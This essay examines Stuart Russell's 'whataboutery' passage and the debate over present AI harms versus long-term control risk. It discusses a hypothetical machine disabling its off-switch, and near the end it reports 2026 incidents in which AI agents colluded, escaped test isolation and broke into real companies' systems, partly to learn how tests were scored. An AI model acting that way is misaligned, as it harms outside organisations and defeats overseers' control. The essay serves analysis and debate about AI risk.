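# Stuart Russell on "whataboutery": do present AI harms give grounds to dismiss long-term risk?

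## What does Russell say about whataboutery in Human Compatible?

Whataboutery is the practice of answering an accusation or concern by raising a different one, typically with a question that begins "What about". In *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019), a book for general readers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell spends about a page (pages 156 to 157) on "Whataboutery", answering people who respond to warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) by asking, "What about the benefits of AI?" In debates about AI, people now also use the word for the argument that AI already does so much damage, through biased decisions, surveillance and disinformation, that the risk of losing control over far more capable machines is not worth discussing. A common gloss credits Russell with refuting that argument in the book, but the section people have in mind is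 about the reply concerning benefits.

Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded and directs the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's leading textbook. Its first edition, in 1995, closed with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", in which they reached no firm conclusion. By 2013 Russell thought that question was possibly the most important one facing humanity. In his 2020 review of *Human Compatible* on Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander valued the book partly as proof that top scientists now took AI safety seriously enough to write books about it.

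### The standard model and the King Midas problem

Russell worries about superintelligence, meaning machines that far exceed the human ability to make decisions in the real world. In 2019 he wrote that several breakthroughs were still missing and that superintelligence was quite unlikely in the next few years. The phrase "long-term risk" comes from that period and implies nothing about when superintelligence will arrive.

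Russell traces the danger to what he calls the standard model of building AI, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. The same scheme appears in control theory, where a controller minimises a cost function, and in statistics, where a learning algorithm minimises an expected loss. The scheme works well as long as the objective is right. In 1960, after watching a program learn to play checkers far better than the man who wrote it, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if people cannot interfere effectively with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

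People can rarely specify everything they care about in a machine's objective. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king in Greek myth who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, got his wish, and starved. In one of Russell's examples, a future system has the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible. It reads the medical literature within hours, picks out millions of promising compounds, and then induces tumours in every living person because that is the quickest way to run the trials. The system has not malfunctioned and has no malice. The people who wrote its objective left out something they cared about, and the optimal plan pushed it to an extreme.

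They also cannot count on correcting the mistake afterwards, and a wrong objective is more dangerous in a more intelligent machine. A sufficiently intelligent machine sent to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off-switch, because it cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off.

### Denial, deflection and instant solutions

In Chapter 6, "The Not-So-Great AI Debate", Russell surveys the objections he had met when presenting this argument and sorts them by what follows the word "but".

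Some people deny that there is a problem, arguing for example that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Others accept the problem but propose an instant solution, such as switching the machine off, sealing it in a box or merging with it. The rest deflect, accepting that the risk is real but arguing that nobody should try to do anything about it. Russell allows that reasonable objections might exist, but says he has yet to see one. Alexander thought this harsh judgment was fair because Russell was defending a fairly weak claim, that if the technology keeps advancing, machines will at some point become smarter than people, and that maybe people should worry about that.

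On page 154, Russell lists three grounds for deflection: that nothing can be done, that something else matters more, and that it is better to keep quiet.

Russell thinks people who say that nobody can control research usually assume that a warning must lead to a ban, although discussing containment failure in nuclear plants is not a proposal to ban nuclear physics. He adds that scientists have held back before. Biologists worried about splicing genes between organisms met at Asilomar in California in 1973 and 1975, agreed to a moratorium on such experiments and then drew up safety guidelines. More than fifty countries later prohibited heritable changes to the human genome. But he calls the lesson for AI mixed. Editing embryos is an easily identifiable procedure that needs special equipment, and it belongs to a branch of medicine that was already closely supervised. General-purpose AI has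 none of these features, and as of 2019 he knew of no plausible form for a regulation to curtail the research.

Russell also responds, more briefly, to two arguments for keeping quiet about risk. Robert Atkinson, who directed a technology-policy foundation in Washington, had suggested that talk of risk would reduce funding for AI. Russell replies that if no one knew of the risks, no one would pay for work on reducing them. The psychologist Steven Pinker had argued that calling attention to serious risks is counterproductive because the culture of safety in advanced societies will take care of them. Russell replies that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out what could fail. He compares Pinker's argument to saying that nobody needs to call an ambulance after a hit-and-run because somebody will call one.

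That leaves "the importance of doing something else entirely", which corresponds to the section "Whataboutery". Russell does not discuss rival problems there, such as poverty, climate change or the damage that AI was already doing.

### The passage on whataboutery

Russell begins by recalling how he learned the word "whataboutery" from a British politician's adviser, who had had to deal with it at public meetings. Whatever the politician's speech was about, somebody would ask, "What about the plight of the Palestinians?"

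The word "whataboutery" came out of the Troubles, the conflict in Northern Ireland that ran from the late 1960s to 1998. According to Word Histories' *the coinage of an Irish political term* (2018), the Irish Times printed a letter on 30 January 1974 in which Sean O'Conaill complained of "the Whatabouts", people who met every condemnation of the Provisional IRA with a list of the other side's crimes. Three days later the columnist John Healy, referring to the letter, wrote of "Whataboutery". The lexicographer Ben Zimmer, whose findings Patsy McGarry reported in *In a Word . . . Whataboutism* (2017), treats the later form "whataboutism" as another name for *tu quoque* (Latin for "you also"), the fallacy of meeting an accusation with a counter-accusation. Word Histories' definition also covers raising a different issue. Russell needs this wider sense because a person who mentions the benefits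 of AI is not accusing anyone.

Russell gives two examples from AI. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in 2016 that "doom-and-gloom predictions often fail to consider the potential benefits of AI", and cited fewer medical errors and car accidents as examples. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook said in 2017, during a public quarrel with Elon Musk, that arguing against AI means arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis of the sick. Russell takes both men to mean that talking about AI's risks ignores or even negates its benefits. He calls this "precisely backwards", for two reasons.

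Russell argues that if AI had no potential benefits, there would be no economic or social impetus for research, and so no danger of anyone ever reaching human-level AI. On this view, the benefits are part of the argument for worrying because they attract money and talent. Russell puts the economic value of human-level AI in the thousands of trillions of dollars. His argument seems to answer Etzioni's complaint directly, but it does not settle how to weigh the benefits against the risk. Someone could agree that the benefits drive the research and still think they justify the risk.

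Russell's other reason is that "if the risks are not successfully mitigated, there will be no benefits". Taken literally, that is too strong. The benefits Etzioni and Zuckerberg mention come from systems far short of superintelligence, and a patient whose illness a machine detects this year has benefited whatever happens later. The claim does hold for benefits that would have come after a catastrophe, which on Russell's account include nearly everything that makes superintelligence attractive. Safety work is therefore a condition of getting most of the benefits, rather than something to weigh against them.

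Zuckerberg has a better case than the quotation suggests. The World Economic Forum's *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI* (2017) quotes him more fully. He agreed that people need to be careful about what they build and how it will be used, and he directed the remark about cars at those "arguing for slowing down the process of building AI". The lives that might be saved if progress came sooner are a relevant reason not to slow down, so mentioning them in reply to such a proposal does not change the subject. Russell had not proposed slowing down in this chapter. His complaint is fair when applied to people who treat every mention of risk as opposition to AI, but it does not answer those who object to delay.

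Russell had already replied to Etzioni's sentence three years before the book. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe compared it to telling engineers who study meltdowns that they are forgetting about cheap electricity. They also pointed out that it did not apply to its main target, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had provoked Etzioni. Bostrom expected enormous good to come of AI if people managed to control it. In a response printed below theirs, Etzioni apologised for quoting a personal jibe at Bostrom and said that claims about risk should rest on data, but he did not return to the point about benefits.

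### Does nuclear power support the argument?

The only evidence Russell gives in the passage is the history of nuclear power. He writes that accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 severely curtailed the industry's growth, so the world lost much of the benefit nuclear energy could have provided. Italy abandoned nuclear power in 1990, and Belgium, Germany, Spain and Switzerland announced plans to do the same. According to the book, the world has commissioned new plants since 1990 at about a tenth of the rate before Chernobyl.

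That last figure is different in the version of the chapter Russell wrote for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). There the tenth refers to net new capacity added per year from 1991 to 2010, compared with the years immediately before Chernobyl. Net capacity subtracts the plants that closed, so it can fall steeply even while new ones open. The magazine's wording is more careful, since it names the quantity and the years. But the period ends before Fukushima, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of that accident. Russell also doesn't separate the accidents from other reasons for building fewer reactors, such as cost or slower growth in electricity demand, in either version.

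Italy is stronger evidence because the link between accident and withdrawal is direct. It had four reactors when voters effectively ended the programme in a 1987 referendum after Chernobyl, and they rejected nuclear power again after Fukushima. Giada Zampano reported in *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026) that the Senate gave final approval on 23 September 2026, by 81 votes to 51, to a law that opens the way for its return. The law authorises no reactors, and construction is still years off, but the government now has twelve months to write rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites.

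The example supports a weaker claim than the one Russell attaches to it. Because of a disaster on the other side of the continent, Italy went without its own nuclear power for nearly four decades. It still got some of the benefits by buying electricity from its neighbours' nuclear plants, and the loss may turn out to be reversible. Superintelligence differs on this last point, which strengthens Russell's case. Italians could change their minds because they were still in charge of the decision after the accident, whereas Russell warns in chapter 5 that there are "no do-overs" with superintelligent systems acting on a global scale.

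### Why the passage does not answer the argument from present harms

Nothing on these two pages concerns biased decisions, surveillance or any other harm from existing AI. The IEEE Spectrum article confirms that Russell understood his argument as a reply to the charge that people who worry about AI are Luddites, enemies of technology. He leaves out the word "whataboutery" there but keeps both replies, and he introduces the remarks by Etzioni and Zuckerberg as another version of that charge. Critics who point to present harms are hardly making it, since many of them are warning about AI themselves.

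Russell's replies to people who point to AI's benefits do not apply to present harms either. He argues that without the benefits there would be no research and hence no danger, but research does not depend on biased decisions or surveillance. He also argues that unmanaged risk would destroy the benefits. A catastrophe would end the present harms too, but that is no reason to ignore them or to attend to the catastrophe.

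The adviser's story comes closer. The plight of the Palestinians is a real and present wrong, and the questioner raises it at a meeting about something else, much as a critic might raise biased software in a discussion of superintelligence. The likeness makes it easy to see how the label spread from one case to the other. But calling an objection whataboutery does not refute it. When time and money are short, "this other thing matters more" can be a good reason, depending on the facts of the case.

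Russell mentions whataboutery twice in the chapter, both times in passing. On page 146 he refers to people who think "there are more important things to focus on than the end of civilization", a phrasing that makes the position sound absurd before anyone has argued for it. On page 154 he lists "the importance of doing something else entirely". He doesn't argue against it in either place, so readers have to infer his answer from elsewhere in the book, mainly from his reply to people who find the risk too distant and his account of the damage that simple algorithms already do.

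## What is Russell's answer to the argument from present harms?

Russell accepts the premise of the argument from present harms, that AI already does serious damage, but rejects the conclusion that long-term risk is not worth discussing. His position is consistent because present harms and long-term risks can both be real.

A critic who dismisses long-term risk because of present harms has to add a further claim. One possible claim is that present harms matter so much more that long-term risk should get nothing until somebody has dealt with those harms. Another is that loss of control is too unlikely or too remote to bother with. A third is that talking about loss of control makes present harms worse by drawing attention and money away from them.

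These claims need different support. If loss of control is extremely improbable, nobody needs to prepare for it, whether or not AI has already hurt anyone. The claim about priority does rely on present harms, but in its strict form it is a rule that hardly anyone follows elsewhere. Hospitals, for example, set broken wrists while cancer remains uncured. The claim about interference depends on how attention and funding actually move, so settling it takes evidence.

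### When "what about" is a fair question

Textbooks usually class "what about" replies as fallacies of relevance. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Whataboutisms, Exclusion and Silencing* (2022) gives the example of people who responded to grief over the terrorist attack in Nice by asking where the mourners had been for Syria or Bangladesh. On the traditional account, such a question breaks the rule that a reply must be relevant to the point at issue. Bowell (2020), in *Whataboutisms, Arguments and Argumentative Harm*, connects these replies with the fallacy of relative privation, dismissing a problem because a worse one exists. Bowell thinks they tend to be bad arguments but accepts that some are good.

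In *What About Whataboutism?* (2024), the philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey give an account that helps tell good whataboutery from bad. They hold that someone who asks "what about" is questioning whether the speaker has weighed all the evidence or made the right comparison. The question is about how the speaker reached a conclusion and need not show that the conclusion is false.

On this account, whether the question is fair depends on what the speaker has claimed. If Russell is explaining why a machine sent to fetch coffee would disable its off-switch, a question about biased lending software changes the subject, because facts about loans can't make the explanation right or wrong. But in the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), which he gave to a US Senate forum that December, he quoted a public declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority".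 The question about lending is a fair reply to that, because nobody can rank one problem without looking at the others. The declaration compares extinction with pandemics and nuclear war but does not mention the harms of existing AI.

Barceló (2015), in *When is a whataboutism not fallacious?*, gives an example of a proper response to a fair challenge. A professor wants to celebrate two people, and a colleague objects that leaving out a third would be unfair. The professor can answer that the good of celebrating the two outweighs the unfairness. This answer may be mistaken, but it addresses the objection. For Russell, the equivalent would be to argue that work on long-term risk is worth doing even given what else the same people and money could do.

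Barceló Aspeitia (2020) argues that "what about" can also express a suspicion that the speaker's stated reasons are not the real ones. A critic might suspect, for example, that a company warns about extinction to keep regulators away from its current products. That could be a good reason to distrust the company, but the danger might still be real.

### What Russell says about harms AI already does

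Russell gives nearly thirty pages of *Human Compatible* to "Misuses of AI", and he puts them before the chapter on superintelligence. He starts with the Stasi, the East German secret police, which by some estimates had more than a quarter of working-age adults as informants. He writes that AI could let a government assign every citizen the equivalent of a personal Stasi operative. He proposes a right to "mental security", meaning a right to live among largely true information. He opposes autonomous weapons because they don't each need a human supervisor, so a buyer with a million times more weapons can kill a million times more people. He spends about two pages on biased decisions, which many critics would put first.

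Russell therefore does not ignore present harms, but in that chapter he describes them without weighing them against long-term risk. In *If We Succeed* (2022), an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he lists surveillance, disinformation, bias, inequality and autonomous weapons, says that the other essays in the volume address them "admirably", and turns to his own concern, control. This amounts to a division of labour, which is a good answer for one researcher choosing a topic but doesn't help a government or a foundation decide how many researchers of each kind to pay.

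In July 2023 Russell testified before a Senate subcommittee. The Center for Human-Compatible AI published the text as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). He discussed bias, manipulation, disinformation and lost jobs, and asked for rules that could adapt to growing risks "while responding to present harms". In the December statement he said he did not wish to imply that anyone should neglect the harms of existing systems, and asked for "adequate attention" to control as well. Almost anyone who thinks both problems are real could agree to that, but it gives legislators no idea how much attention would be adequate.

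A proposal Russell made in December goes further. It would require developers to prove, before release, that their systems will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying themselves, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information or defaming real people. The rule would therefore cover both present harms, such as defamation, and early steps towards loss of control, such as a system copying itself without permission. Russell also expected it to push companies into research on making their systems predictable and controllable. If he is right, some of the work done to prevent present harms would also help with long-term risk.

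### The asteroid argument

Russell has a more developed reply to critics who say that superintelligence is too far off to worry about. He writes that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start trying to stop it. When to start depends on both when the danger will arrive and how long a solution will take. If the asteroid is fifty years away and a defence takes thirty years to build, work must begin within twenty. If people know neither number, they have a reason to begin early.

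This reply does not depend on superintelligence being near. When Oren Etzioni surveyed AI researchers in 2016, Russell was among those who answered that it was more than 25 years away. Etzioni treated that answer as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Russell and Allan Dafoe responded that, by this logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. The objection from distance has since become weaker. Seven years later, in the December statement, Russell reported that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year thought human-level general AI was much closer than previously estimated.

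The asteroid analogy is also a poor match because astronomers in the story have detected the asteroid, while many critics doubt that anything is coming. Russell's remark about NASA fits the real dispute better. The agency works on planetary defence even though no known asteroid poses a significant risk over the next hundred years, and it had yet to find about 74 per cent of the near-Earth objects larger than 460 feet. This example supports some precaution against a danger that may not exist, but not the emergency project that a confirmed asteroid would call for.

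In a well-known response to the book, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell questioned whether there is a danger. Her New York Times essay, *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (Mitchell 2019), discusses Russell's example of a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by eliminating the human population. Mitchell thinks that general intelligence probably cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgement, and that these would temper whatever goals the machine had, though she says she cannot prove this. She also expected generally intelligent AI to take "many decades, if not centuries". Progress since 2019 has made that forecast much harder to defend, but her point about common sense does not depend on it.

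In chapter 6, Russell answers similar arguments by saying that understanding people is different from caring about what they want. A machine might know that people object to its plan and still have no reason to change it, if its objective does not take their objections into account. Mitchell thinks a mind capable of general intelligence would not understand people without also caring about what they want. Present harms are irrelevant to this disagreement, and she does not appeal to them. If she is right, the long-term risk is small however much damage AI does today.

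### Do both problems have the same cause?

Russell also argues that present harms are evidence for long-term risk. He begins, on page 8 of the book, with the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. A company typically sets such an algorithm to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items it shows. Russell argues that changing users achieves this better than learning what they like, because a more predictable user is easier to supply with things to click on, and people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. Nobody instructed the algorithm to make people extreme, but its objective left out what happens to their opinions.

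Russell calls the damage done by social media an early example of the King Midas problem, in which a system pursues an incomplete objective. He fears the same fault in superintelligence. Social media algorithms are very simple and don't even represent that human beings exist. A more capable system with an equally incomplete objective could also deceive people, acquire resources and prevent anyone from interfering. On this view, a critic who points to the damage done by social media has given a reason to worry about long-term risk.

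The evidence for the example is weaker than it sounds in the book. In 2019 Russell listed "the resurgence of fascism" among the consequences of these algorithms. In his July 2023 testimony he said that theoretical analysis and simulations suggest the algorithms manipulate users, and he appealed to common sense for the claim that extreme users are more predictable. The mechanism is plausible, but by his own account nobody had properly tested it, because secrecy at the social media companies made large experiments impossible.

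Even if Russell is right about social media, many present harms do not come from a badly specified objective. A government that wants to find dissidents may build a system that finds them. In automated blackmail, he says, money is a "perfect reward signal" for the software to learn from. An autonomous weapon may kill exactly the people its owner selected. In these cases the machine does what its owner wants, and one that did so more faithfully could do more harm.

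Bias is a mixed case. Russell traces it mainly to the data. A minority group may supply fewer examples, for instance, so predictions about its members may be less accurate. One could also call this a fault in the objective, since a lender that trains a system only to minimise its average error has left fairness out. But Russell reports that no system can satisfy several plausible definitions of fairness together, and that enforcing them reduces both the accuracy of the predictions and the lender's profit. People with different interests and unequal power will dispute which definition to use and who should bear the losses, and a better technique for stating objectives won't resolve those disputes.

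The same difficulty affects the social media example. Midas suffered from his own wish, but a social media company collects the advertising revenue while its users and the wider public bear most of the damage. Russell partly anticipates this when he imagines a reader objecting that advertising revenue was an ignoble goal from the start, and he moves on to a machine with the noble goal of curing cancer. The cancer example preserves his point about superintelligence, but the social media company still has no reason of its own to change its objective, so regulation or public pressure would have to force it to.

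Near the end of the book, Russell considers people who would deliberately misuse advanced AI. He worries less that their schemes would succeed than that they would lose control of badly designed systems. This may well be true of superintelligence, but surveillance harms people when it works as intended. Russell does see the problem of unequal power, and on page 127 he warns of a future split between an elite served by humans and a large underclass "served, and controlled, by machines". He doesn't attribute that split to the standard model, and it would be hard to do so. The shared-cause argument works for harms that nobody intended, if the evidence holds up. For deliberate harms, he needs to rely on measures such as law and regulation.

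### How much effort should each problem get?

The objection that gives Russell the most trouble came from a reviewer who did not dismiss long-term risk. Kanta Dihal, who studied stories about AI at the University of Cambridge, reviewed his work for Physics Today in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (2020). She called his treatment of current ethical issues commendable, but wished he had asked whether superintelligence should get so much attention when existing AI already causes enough problems. She agreed that a few brilliant people should think about it, but stressed "a few".

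Her question is harder than whether both problems deserve attention, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 100 units of effort to divide. Putting x units into present harms does 10√x of good, and putting y units into long-term risk does 5√y. Because of the square roots, each extra unit does less good than the one before. The best division is where the last unit would do equal good in either place, so 5/√x must equal 2.5/√y. That makes x four times y, or 80 units for present harms and 20 for long-term risk.

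Now suppose the two kinds of work interfere, so that each unit spent on long-term risk also cancels one unit of work on present harms. Then only 100 − 2y units remain effective against present harms, and the best value of y falls to 100/18, or about 5.6. If the two kinds of work help each other, the best value of y rises. The table gives the best division under these and a few other assumptions.

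| Assumption | Units for present harms | Units for long-term risk |
|---|---|---|
| Returns of 10√x and 5√y | 80 | 20 |
| Each unit on long-term risk also removes one from present harms | 94.4 | 5.6 |
| Each unit on long-term risk also does half a unit's work on present harms | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Work on long-term risk is twice as productive (10√y) | 50 | 50 |
| Constant returns of 10x and 5y | 100 | 0 |

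Long-term risk keeps a share in the first four rows because the square root makes the first units given to either problem extremely productive. Anyone who uses that formula has already assumed that both problems deserve something. Constant returns remove that assumption, so all 100 units go to the problem with the higher return. In the last row that is present harms, but it would be long-term risk if the two returns were swapped.

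Dihal supports her view by arguing that superintelligence is a much smaller risk to Russell's children than catastrophic global warming or a world war. The relative size of the risks is relevant, but it doesn't establish where further work would do the most good, since a larger danger may already have far more people working on it. Dihal would also need to show that further work on superintelligence achieves less than further work on the alternatives.

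Russell's arguments about asteroids and social media don't establish how much should be done about long-term risk, and his own proposals differ in scale. He ends chapter 6 by endorsing Scott Alexander's observation that sceptics and believers both want "a couple of bright people" to start on preliminary aspects of the problem, which is hardly more than Dihal was willing to grant. Ten pages earlier, he says that avoiding the risks will take "a substantial amount of work", including rebuilding the foundations of AI. By December 2023 he was asking the Senate to keep systems off the market until their developers had shown them to be safe.

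## Why do critics call long-term risk a distraction, and what is said in reply?

Many critics who call long-term risk a distraction from present harms work in AI ethics, a research community concerned mainly with bias, privacy, misinformation and labour. The people they criticise mostly work in AI safety, which studies how humans could lose control of far more capable machines. The two communities fell out publicly in 2023 over two documents that Russell had signed.

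### How the dispute became public

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and tens of thousands of others signed it. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, listed bias, disinformation, autonomous weapons and damage to labour markets among the reasons for a pause.

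The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the biases and environmental costs of large language models. Its authors objected within days. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, they agreed with some of the proposals but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They were more worried about exploited workers, data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power. One of them, Margaret Mitchell (not the Melanie Mitchell who responded to Russell's book), told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

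The one-sentence declaration on extinction that Russell later quoted to the Senate forum was released on 30 May. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists him as a signatory, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Unlike the declaration, the press release also calls it crucial to address the harms people already feel. Four weeks later, the journal Nature ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

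These critics would reject the label "whataboutery", because they think the talk of extinction changes the subject. "Stochastic Parrots" had already documented harms when the letter's organisers cited it in support of different priorities. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever Receding Horizon of the Future* makes a similar complaint about Sam Altman of OpenAI, who signed the extinction statement soon after suggesting that European rules on matters such as copyright, privacy and policing might drive his company out of Europe. Who is changing the subject depends on what is under discussion. An executive who brings up superintelligence while legislators are discussing facial recognition is changing it, and so is a critic who brings up facial recognition at a hearing on superintelligence.

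### Attention and money are limited

The fullest version of this argument is in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues (three Montreal academics and a Google vice president). They write that governments pass only so many laws a year and researchers cannot study every danger. People also take cues from one another about what to attend to, so a danger as dramatic as extinction can pull a whole field towards it. They think giving priority to existential risk may weaken work on known harms, but that giving priority to known harms would not weaken work on existential risk. They object to ranking existential risk with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, though they do not want research on it to stop.

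In their best example, the two aims require opposite rules, and more money would not remove the conflict. Restricting the open release of AI models makes sense if the fear is that a system will escape human control, but it could also make AI less transparent and help a few companies keep a monopoly.

The researchers Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who helped draft the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, replied to the distraction claim in TIME magazine. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), they argue that present harms and extinction risk share root causes. One is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably do what people intend. They mention a health care algorithm meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most. It used past spending as a stand-in for need, and because less money had been spent on Black patients, it discriminated against them.

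That is close to Russell's argument about badly specified objectives, but Brauner and Chan also blame competition between organisations that face little accountability. This second cause covers cases his argument handles poorly. The Dutch tax authority, for example, replaced human judgement with AI risk profiles for efficiency, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. Someone with the power to inspect and stop the system might have helped those families even if better ways of stating objectives would not have.

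Brauner and Chan propose public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on social effects. Of these, audits best address both present harms and long-term risk, because auditors have already found bias in facial recognition and could also look for systems that evade control. Monitoring large amounts of computing power is less effective against present harms, because a tax office can ruin people with a program too small for such monitoring to catch.

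Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that limited attention is the critics' real concern. He points out that nobody calls police incompetence a distraction from police corruption, and that more coverage of one would probably bring more coverage of the other. He thinks people say "X distracts from Y" mainly when rival groups champion X and Y. Americans who want compassionate treatment for drug addiction, by contrast, do call the war on cartels a distraction, and the two policies tend to have opposing supporters. In his view, taking extinction risk seriously raises the standing of the people who warned about it and lowers the standing of those who dismissed them, along with their other causes.

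This may explain some of the bitterness, but people's motives for making an argument don't show that it is wrong. One of Byrnes's readers objected that, to a sceptic, the right comparison is between police corruption and police officers possessed by demons. Someone who thinks a danger is imaginary has an ordinary reason to resent the time spent on it. Another reader pointed out that newspapers assign reporters to particular subjects, so a story about extinction may well replace another story about technology.

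The mathematician Olle Häggström, who places himself mostly on the AI safety side, treats whether concern about long-term risk draws attention away from present harms as an open empirical question. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024), he asks the reader to imagine two neighbouring fields that share a pool of attention. If the pool is fixed, one field's gain is the other's loss, but interest in one may enlarge the pool. Suppose AI ethics has 60 of 100 units, and alarm about extinction raises the total to 150 while cutting the share of ethics to 45 per cent. Ethics then has 67.5 units, up from 60. Häggström also expected both camps to call for the other's silence about equally often, but found that such calls come overwhelmingly from AI ethics.

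### Companies gain when regulators look to the future

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, makes a more political argument. She helped organise Google employees against a Pentagon contract and says the company forced her out in 2019, which Google disputes. In the Fast Company interview *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she responded to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google to warn about superhuman AI. She said such warnings draw attention away from the handful of corporations that decide what AI does and whom it serves.

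El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, quotes her making the same case in November 2025. She reportedly said that science-fiction scenarios were distracting the public while three or four companies amassed power. He appears to be the only source for those words, so the 2023 interview is better evidence of her view. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, reports that Timnit Gebru, who also co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", accused AI companies that October of "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to gain influence over their own regulators.

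American policy offers some support for this. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour, but that its strongest requirements applied to very large models and future systems. That fits the claim that regulators were focused on the future. It is weaker evidence that the companies gained, since the requirements fell on the largest developers, who had to share technical information with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

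Brauner and Chan reply that most people who signed the extinction statement were academics with no industry job. This answers the charge that the statement was an industry ploy, but not Whittaker's argument, because a company can profit from a warning that independent professors sincerely believe. Häggström concedes part of her case, writing that the heads of the three leading laboratories pay at least lip service to safety but race ahead anyway.

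*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) responds to that contradiction by arguing that if executives believe their systems, or the next ones, might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything to governments. This is a fair test of the executives, and Russell does better on it, given what he asked of the Senate.

### Extinction is too speculative to guide policy

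Richards and colleagues accept that superintelligence could in principle cause extinction, but they think it very unlikely and argue that people would see it coming. Before a machine could do without humans, it would need fully automated mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories. To kill people on a large scale, it would need control of weapons of mass destruction. They call each of these steps a "checkpoint" at which people could notice the danger and intervene, and conclude that policy can wait until one is near.

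Critics also compare the case for acting now to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the wager outweighs every other concern, however unlikely hell may be. The critics are right to warn against reasoning from infinities, but the case for precaution doesn't need them. If there were one chance in a thousand of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected loss would be eight million lives. At one in ten million, it would be 800. Nobody has a reliable way to tell which probability is closer to the truth.

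The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly think this uncertainty counts against the critics. In *Nature and the Machines* (2023), their response to the Nature editorial, they argue that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They cite the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For AI, Price and Connelly suggest a safety standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. They say Nature's editors could not possibly have established that the risk was so low.

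The comparison with aviation is rough, as they admit, because airlines learn their accident rate from millions of flights and there will be no such record for extinction. Still, the argument shifts the burden of proof to critics, who can't simply say that extinction is unproven, since that is true of any disaster that hasn't happened yet. Richards and colleagues would answer that society already lives with such risks, and they note that it spends relatively little on deflecting asteroids. Russell draws the opposite lesson from asteroids, but both can be right, since society does have a programme to deflect them, even if it is small.

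### What the 2026 incidents show

The objection that long-term risk is speculative was easier to make in 2023 than it is now. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the evaluation organisation METR examined how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that was not part of the cybersecurity test they were taking. The testers had meant to keep the agents isolated, but the agents communicated with one another and hundreds joined the attack. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored.

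Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), described four cases in which its models broke into real systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

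These incidents count against the idea that people will pass a series of visible checkpoints with time to react at each. One such checkpoint, isolating a system during a test, failed at two leading laboratories in one summer. The incidents also make El Louadi's argument outdated. He wrote in November 2025 that nobody had observed "autonomous strategic awareness" in AI, though he acknowledged that his data stopped in 2025. Hundreds of agents cooperating against a target outside their test look like at least a weak form of such awareness.

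These incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. Breaking into a company's computers to find out how a test is scored is very different from wanting to kill people or being able to. In Anthropic's cases, human error made the break-ins possible, and people could still investigate and change the tests afterwards. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a million could reasonably raise that estimate on this evidence, but the incidents don't show what the new estimate should be. They do make it harder to sort AI's dangers into present and future ones, since each break-in harmed or endangered a real organisation and was also a failure of control.

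### Whose suffering counts

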